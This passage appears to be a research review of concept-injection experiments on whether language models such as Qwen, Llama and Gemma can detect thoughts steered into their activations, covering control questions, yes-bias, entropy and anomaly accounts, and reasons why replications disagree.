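The standard experiment asks only the detection question, with and without an injected vector. An experimenter can expose a bias toward "yes" by also injecting the vector and asking a question whose correct answer is "no", or can avoid yes-or-no questions by using a task such as naming the altered sentence.

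Small control samples are a separate weakness. Lederman and Mahowald found no false positives in 30 control trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama, but these results are compatible with true false-positive rates of up to about 10% and 6%. Qwen's 53.9% detection rate at layer 30 is far above that range. Its 3.6% rate at layer 80 and Llama's 4.3% rate at layer 70 fall within it, so the control trials can't rule out that those detections are false positives.

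### How close should the control question be?

Lindsey checked whether injection biases Opus 4.1 towards answering "yes" by asking it 20 unrelated questions, ten about facts and ten about the model itself, and found no such bias. Lederman and Mahowald put the same questions to Qwen and Llama, using the ten concepts that each model detected best and 750 injected trials per question. Without an injection, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the questions. With one, it answered "yes" to these 18 in only 1.8% of trials on average. Most of those answers came from a single question, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which it answered "yes" in 22.7% of trials. Qwen often guesses "apple", so this may be a bias towards fruit rather than towards "yes". Among the questions that Llama normally answered "no", the highest rate of "yes" answers under injection was 11.2%, for whether snakes have eyelids.

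These questions are easy to tell apart from the detection question, so the researchers also wrote some that resemble it more closely. The new questions kept the structure of the original prompt, including the statement that half of the trials are controls, but changed what the model had to report.

| Question to Qwen during an injection | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 18 unrelated questions | 1.8% on average, over all layers and strengths |
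| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | 16.3% at layer 30 and a strength of 6 |
| Do you have hands you can feel right now? | 29% at layer 30 and a strength of 6 |
| Did a researcher inject a thought into another model? | As high as for Qwen itself at many layers |

Without an injection, Qwen always answered "no" to the question about the cow, so the injection caused the false "yes" answers. This happened only when the prompt resembled the original experiment. Lindsey's questions would not reveal a bias like this.

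At the layers where the researchers consider detection most credible, every control rate was lower than the detection rate, but the margin depends on the control. The paper gives detection rates of 30% to 60% for comparison. At 60%, the margin is about 58 percentage points over the unrelated questions, 44 over the cow control and 31 over the hands control.

Even the smallest margin isn't a reliable estimate of detection, because the bias may differ between questions. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that Qwen accepts the claim that it has an injected thought more readily than the claim that it has hands because it has some access to its own state. But a bias towards plausible claims would produce the same order, since an injected thought is more plausible for a language model than hands.

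The question about another model is harder to interpret. Qwen has no evidence about the other model, so answering "yes" is unjustified, but Qwen could still be reacting to a disturbance in its own activations and attributing it to the wrong model. A high rate of "yes" answers therefore shows that Qwen's reports aren't specifically about itself, but doesn't show that it failed to register the injection.

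### A revised reading of the third-person test

Lederman and Mahowald drew a stronger conclusion in an earlier version of their paper. At some early layers, Qwen said "yes" much more often about itself than about another model, which they took as evidence that it had direct access to its own state and wasn't merely inferring that something had happened. In the current version, they explain why they lost confidence in that reading.

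The third-person prompt was much longer than the original because it contained a transcript of the conversation. When the researchers asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt with the same transcript, "yes" answers were also rare at early layers. Prompt length, rather than the difference between self and other, seems to have caused the gap.

They also wrote a short third-person prompt, which asks Qwen about thoughts injected into a second participant called Chat. Qwen said "yes" to this prompt far more often than to the long third-person prompt, though often still significantly less than when asked about itself. The remaining gap supports their original reading, but they give it less weight because the results depend so much on wording and the prompt uses a chat role that the model doesn't normally see.

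The revision also affects their other experiments. They focused some later analyses on layers and strengths at which Qwen rarely said "yes" about another model. If the long prompt caused those low rates, the rates are weaker evidence that these settings are free of bias.

### Does an injection push every answer towards "yes"?

Hahami and colleagues found a much more general bias in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected the same vectors while asking factual questions whose answer is "no". At layer 0 and a strength of 5, the injection moved the scores towards "YES" by 3.22 on the factual questions and 3.19 on the detection question. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the average difference between the two shifts was −0.01.

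The shifts also correlated at 0.999, but their equal size is stronger evidence, because any two effects that grow with strength tend to correlate. The researchers conclude that a general shift towards "YES" entirely explains the apparent detection in this test. Victor Godet had reported a similar pattern for Mistral-22B in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025).

Lindsey's control doesn't rule out such a shift, because it counts answers and doesn't measure the scores behind them. Suppose that an injection raises "yes" relative to "no" by 4 on every question:

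| Question | "Yes" minus "no", before and after | Probability of "yes", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | −8 → −4 | 0.03% → 1.8% |
| Detection question | −4 → 0 | 1.8% → 50% |

An experimenter who counted answers would see many new detections and almost no change on the factual question, although the shift was the same on both questions. We don't know whether this happened in Claude, because Lindsey did not publish the scores.

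The main reply to Hahami and Godet is that, in their own tasks without a yes-or-no answer, models located injections more often than chance, which a general preference for "YES" can't explain. Zou and colleagues designed their task partly in response to this problem, having the model choose between "none" and ten position labels.

Other evidence also suggests that larger models don't simply prefer "yes". In Gemma3-27B, a vector and its opposite can both lead to a report. Gemma and Qwen3-235B also kept detecting injections, with no false positives, when the prompt rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. This makes it less likely that they claimed detection just to talk about the concept. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether larger models really can detect injections or whether the earlier tests needed stricter controls.

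### Or does it make the model less certain?

On the entropy account, an injection lowers the model's confidence in whichever answer it would have given, rather than favouring "yes". A confident "no" therefore shifts towards "yes", and vice versa.

Tests on 14 open models give this account some support. On average, injections shifted answers to the detection question no further towards "yes" than answers to factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. The most confident "no" answers shifted furthest. Answers to questions where "yes" is obviously correct, such as whether the Earth is round, shifted towards "no", which a general preference for "yes" can't explain.

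Lederman and Mahowald's results similarly hint that an injection may leave the model undecided. Qwen answered "yes" to two of Lindsey's 20 questions without an injection. When a concept was injected, it answered "yes" to those two in 54.0% and 51.5% of trials, close to the 50% we would expect from an undecided model. But they asked each question only once without an injection, so Qwen may have been undecided already.

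One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* replied that the tests on 14 models kept the steering on while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, the steering stops before the question, and the model still picks the injected concept from a list more often than chance. A loss of confidence can't explain how it picks the right concept. The reply is less convincing for detection, because an injection that has ended could still make the model less certain through the keys and values it left in the cache.

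The entropy account also can't explain the highest detection rates. An injection that only reduces confidence can make "yes" at most as likely as "no". Gemma reported some concepts almost every time, so something else must have made "yes" the more likely answer for those concepts. Reduced confidence could still explain some detections of concepts that Gemma reported less often.

### An injected thought or just something odd?

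Singh and colleagues object that in the standard experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct "yes" can't show which one the model is reporting. This objection would apply even if injections never biased a model towards "yes".

They therefore added trials in which the prompt, rather than a vector, pushes the model towards a concept. In this condition, which they call "gaslight", the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with the concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. The researchers don't alter the activations directly, so a model that detects only direct interventions should not report one.

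When they could answer only that there was an injected thought or that there wasn't, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detection and very few false positives. But they also often reported an injection in the gaslight trials, where a prompt told the model what it was obsessed with. This is somewhat reasonable, since such a prompt does put a thought into the model's context, and the model had no better answer to choose.

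The researchers then added a third answer option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose the answer for altered activations. Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the answer that there had been no intervention. Gemma3-27B also reproduced Lindsey's pattern with two answers and failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two answers doesn't show that the models can introspect, but they don't conclude that the models can't. The strong preferences for one answer also leave open whether the models had information about the source of the manipulation that they didn't use.

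Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly isn't an alternative to introspection. They apply Lindsey's criteria, under which a report can be introspective if it depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's earlier output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They also point out that their models failed to report random vectors, which a mechanism that responds to any large disturbance should have detected.

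Odd text alone doesn't always lead to a report either. In Lederman and Mahowald's priming experiment, Qwen and Llama had no false positives even when an unexplained word such as "Bread" replaced the model's "Ok". But a stray word is a much weaker disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed with something, so this result limits the objection but doesn't fully answer it.

Part of the disagreement is about what introspection means. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the fact that its state has changed. They note that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation passes a threshold could detect injections reliably, but few people would call it introspective. By this standard, even a model that separated all three kinds of trial would not have passed, because it might have learned to recognise the typical signs of each.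 They argue that settling the question will require evidence about the mechanism, and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step.

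## Why do studies of the same open-weight model reach different results?

Concept-injection studies of the same model can report opposite results because they usually differ in several steering and scoring choices at once. This has happened with Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-4B. On Llama, one study found no successes around layers where the other found very few, so the results conflict less than they seem to. On Qwen3-235B, the reported rates appear to differ, perhaps mainly because one study averaged over several steering strengths. On Qwen3-4B, the studies seem to have used different tasks.

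### Llama 3.1 405B: no successes in 400 trials

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* is a 2026 LessWrong post that strictly applies Lindsey's four conditions (coherence, a claim of detection, the right concept and the right order). None of 400 injected trials met all four, and none of 80 control trials produced a false positive. The author then tried more closely spaced strengths, and also layers 70, 90 and 100, and again found no successes. In contrast, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Lederman and Mahowald, reports detection in the same model at every layer tested.

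| Setting | LessWrong post | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 84, then 70, 90 and 100 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10 |
| Strengths | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18, then a finer sweep | 3 to 11, of which they kept 7 to 10 |
| Vector scaling | Not stated | Raw difference vectors |
| Concepts | 2 ("love" and text in all capitals) | 821 |
| Trials per concept, layer and strength | 20 for each of two prompts | 1 |
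| Numerical precision | 8-bit | Not given in the methods section |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude 3 Haiku |
| What counts | All four conditions together | Detection and naming, scored separately |
| Result | 0 of 400 | At layer 30, 31.7% detection and 12.9% introspection |

The choice of layer could account for most of the difference. The post's author chose layer 84, two thirds of the way through the model, to match Lindsey's best layer in Claude and because pilot runs on smaller models had worked best there. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama does best much earlier. At layer 80, the closest they tested to 84, the model claimed an injection and named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies. If that had been the true rate in all 400 of the post's trials, the chance of seeing no successes would have been

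0.993⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 6%

The choice of strengths makes a null result even more likely. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama's coherence collapsed almost completely at strength 11. The post describes a similar turning point at about 11 for capitals and somewhat lower for "love". Below that point the text was coherent but the concept didn't appear, while above it the model named the concept reliably but wrote things like "That's a that's a lovely. No, that's a that." If the two strength scales are similar, only one of the five original strengths, 10, is in the usable range. That leaves 80 useful trials, and the chance of no successes is 0.993⁸⁰, or 57%. The author has published the code, so anyone could check how the vectors were scaled.

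Two concepts are also a very small sample. In Gemma3-27B, 258 of 500 concepts had a detection rate below 32%, so two concepts picked at random would both fall below that rate about 27% of the time. Neither "love" nor all capitals is on Lederman and Mahowald's list, so the two studies have no concept in common.

Scoring could also account for part of the difference. In most of the detections in Lederman and Mahowald's study, the model did not correctly name the injected concept, so they would be failures under the post's scoring. Their grader was also more lenient. But they still found a 12.9% introspection rate at layer 30, which stricter grading would probably reduce, but not to zero.

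Other differences can't explain the null result, or can explain very little of it:

- **Denominator.** Dropping incoherent replies raises a rate only if there are some successes to begin with.
- **False positives.** Neither study found any, so a difference in how readily the model says "yes" without an injection isn't the cause.
- **Software.** The author steered the model with *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for vLLM, which is a program for running large models quickly. The author suggests that a small difference in the injection code could matter. But the steering clearly reached the model, because strong injections made it write about the concept.

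The effect of numerical precision is harder to judge. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 GB. The eight graphics processors that the author rented had only 640 GB of memory, so the author stored each parameter in 8 bits. A typical 8-bit format rounds each number by up to about 6%, compared with about 0.4% for the usual 16-bit format. If the rounding errors are roughly independent, they act like a small random vector added to the activation, which models are not very sensitive to. But errors could still build up over the model's 126 layers, and the author says that precision remains a possible explanation.

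One rerun would separate the effects of the steering settings from those of the other differences. It would keep the original software, precision, prompt and strict grading, but inject 50 of Lederman and Mahowald's concepts at layer 30, using raw vectors and strengths from 7 to 10. One trial for each concept and strength makes 200 trials. Even if only a fifth of the replies were coherent, a success rate of 12.9% among them would give about five successes. A few successes would show that the original null result came from the layer, strengths or concepts, while none would suggest that precision, software or the stricter grading caused it.

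### Is the ability specific to Claude?

The post's author tentatively concludes from the null result that being very large and having assistant training isn't enough in general, since Llama 405B meets both conditions. The author suspects that Anthropic's own training produces the ability, perhaps by weakening gates like those in Gemma that keep the model at its default "No".

Results from Google's Gemma3-27B are strong evidence against this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses nearly the same conditions as Lindsey, including the rule that the model must not name the concept before claiming to detect it. Based on how often Gemma detected a concept and how often it named the concepts it detected, its introspection rate is between 18% and 25%, similar to the 20% for Claude Opus 4.1.

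The researchers ran the gate experiments on Gemma, but the post cites them as evidence about Anthropic's models. In Gemma, the leading gate still responded to injections in the same way after the researchers removed the refusal direction. The gates therefore seem to be at least partly separate from the model's tendency to refuse, although the post suggests that the two may be the same.

In the comments, the *Introspection or entropy* author suggests that lower confidence and continued steering explain the apparent introspection in open models. The null result's author likes this explanation but replies that it can't settle a question about Anthropic's training, because none of the 14 models tested was Claude. Both agree that the decisive experiment would be to run the entropy tests on Claude, which only Anthropic can do.

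### Qwen3-235B: the same layer, different rates

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests Qwen3-235B at layer 75 but doesn't claim that this layer is the best, so its choice of layer doesn't conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection peaks at layer 30. The two studies' detection rates at layer 75 are harder to reconcile.

| Setting | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Lederman and Mahowald |
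|---|---|---|
| Strength | 4 | Average over 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6 |
| Vectors | Raw difference vectors | Raw difference vectors |
| Concepts | Lindsey's 50 and 450 others | Lindsey's 50 and 771 others |
| Prompt | Lindsey's wording, with trial numbers 1 to 10 | Lindsey's wording, with "Trial 1" |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Top-p | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Grader | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Incoherent replies | Count as "no" | Dropped |
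| Numerical precision | Not given in the methods section | Not given in the methods section |
| Detection at layer 75 | Higher than Gemma3-27B's, which is about 38% | 22.7% in the unprimed trials of the second experiment |

The difference in denominators makes the disagreement worse. Dropping incoherent replies should make Lederman and Mahowald's rate higher than the other study's, but it is lower. If their second experiment actually counted incoherent replies as failures, as the mismatch with their first experiment suggests, the two studies would use the same denominator, but their rates would still differ by at least 15 percentage points.

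Averaging over strengths could produce that gap. In a made-up example, the detection rates at layer 75 are 35%, 40%, 25%, 10% and 3% at the five strengths, from weakest to strongest. The average is 22.6%, even though the rate at a strength of 4 is 40%. The loss of coherence that Lederman and Mahowald found around layer 75 suggests a pattern of this kind. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts only coherent replies as detections, so a rate above 38% means that more than 38% of the replies at layer 75 and a strength of 4 were coherent. If the two studies ran equivalent models, much of the loss of coherence probably happens at higher strengths.

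The sampling settings may matter more than they seem to. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. Top-p then keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least the chosen value, and discards the rest. Suppose the first word of the reply settles the answer and can only be "yes" or "no". A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds of "yes" to the power 1/0.7. If "no" then has a probability of at least 0.8, a top-p of 0.8 removes "yes" altogether.

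| Probability of "yes" at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0 | At temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 80% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, any "yes" with a probability below about 27% would never appear in Lederman and Mahowald's data. Their settings could therefore lower the detection rate for concepts the model only sometimes reports. They could also hide false positives, because a model that gave "yes" a probability of 20% on every control trial would show none. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem for Qwen, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no false positives with the same prompt wording and without these restrictions.

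The trial number in the prompt is a smaller difference between the studies. Detection rates rose slightly with higher trial numbers, so averaging over trials 1 to 10 may give a slightly higher rate than using only "Trial 1". Some numbers outside that range cause false reports, such as "Trial 30", which reliably made the model claim to detect apples without an injection. A replication that numbered its trials from 1 to 100 could produce false positives that did not occur in either study.

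The two studies may not have used the same version of the model. Alibaba released the original Qwen3-235B in April 2025 with a thinking mode that users can turn off, then released a version without that mode in July. Lederman and Mahowald turned the thinking mode off with a command in the prompt, which suggests they used the April version. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls its model only Qwen3-235B, which could mean either version. The two versions were trained differently after the initial text-prediction stage, and in other models that later training strongly affects detection.

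The most useful check may be to regrade existing replies, which requires no new steering. Researchers could take the 821 replies at layer 75 and a strength of 4 from Lederman and Mahowald's sweep and grade them with the instructions from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, counting incoherent replies as "no". If the rate rose to around 40%, averaging and scoring would explain the gap. If it stayed near 20%, the cause would more likely be the sampling settings, the concepts, the precision or the version of the model.

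### Does Qwen3-235B know which concept it detected?

*Introspection or entropy* also tested Qwen3-235B, using the same five strengths as Lederman and Mahowald. In its mismatch test, the researcher asks about one concept, such as "oceans", and injects a vector for either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades". A model that can tell which concept is present should move further towards "yes" when the two concepts match.

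None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree. The author concludes that the models react to the disturbance without recognising what it means. Lederman and Mahowald reach a similar conclusion about the concept, but they regard detecting the disturbance as a form of introspection. The two studies of Qwen3-235B therefore differ mainly in whether they call the result introspection.

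The mismatch test may also miss some ability to identify concepts. It averages over all five strengths and seven depths, including the very end of the network, which could hide an effect that appears at only some settings. It also measures the answer at the first word, but in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments on Qwen, correct names appeared only later in the reply.

*Introspection or entropy* also reverses the question and asks the model whether this was a control trial. An injection moved Qwen3-235B towards "no", the correct answer. But it also moved the model towards "no" on factual questions whose answer is obviously yes, so the shift isn't good evidence that the model noticed the injection.

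### Qwen3-4B: a failed replication and a successful test

One researcher tried to test how much the baseline words matter but gave up because Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 didn't show the introspection effect. The researcher doesn't report the layer, the strength or the number of trials, but seems to have asked Lindsey's question and let the model answer freely. Zou and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B located an injection among ten positions in 54% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing.

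Both results can be true, because the position task is much easier. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 words that worked best. They told the model that the vector "disrupts the hidden state" at one token and that it should name that token's position. They also read the answer from the model's scores for eleven allowed replies. To succeed in Lindsey's version, the model has to say "yes" when its default is "no", name a concept that could be almost anything, and stay coherent.

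The injection layer may matter even more. Zou and colleagues injected at layer 3 of 36. The gate heads, which influence whether the model reports a position, are in layers 17 to 23, and the router heads, which help select the position, are in layer 24. Copying Lindsey's relative depth, about two thirds of the way through the model, would put the injection at layer 24, too late to affect any of these heads while the model processes the prompt. We don't know whether the failed attempt used such a late layer, or whether free answers depend on the same heads, but a late injection alone could explain a null result.

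Qwen3-4B can also answer "no" while still carrying usable information about an injection. In trials without an injection, Zou and colleagues copied in the gate heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at another. Qwen named the router heads' position in 38.0% of trials and the gate heads' position in 2.9%. In trials with a real injection, resetting the gate heads made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads kept their outputs from an injected trial.

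*OWMI*, a report from August 2026, found a similar gap in other open models. The models' answers did not reveal whether the experimenters had altered their activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe did even better on activations from later layers, so the trace had not faded. But a probe is trained on labelled examples to find whatever the experimenters added, and random vectors leave detectable traces even in untrained networks. Its accuracy therefore shows that the activations contained the information, but does not show that the model could use it in an answer.

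To find out why the free-answer attempt failed, a researcher could repeat Zou and colleagues' injections, including the screened words, layer 3 and the single steered token, and change only the question. The model would have to say in its own words whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. It should still be able to write a normal reply, since only one token of the prompt is steered. If it reported the injections, the original failure probably came from the steering settings or the choice of concepts. If it kept answering "no", the obstacle would be the free-answer format, and Qwen3-4B's success would depend on choosing from a short list of answers.
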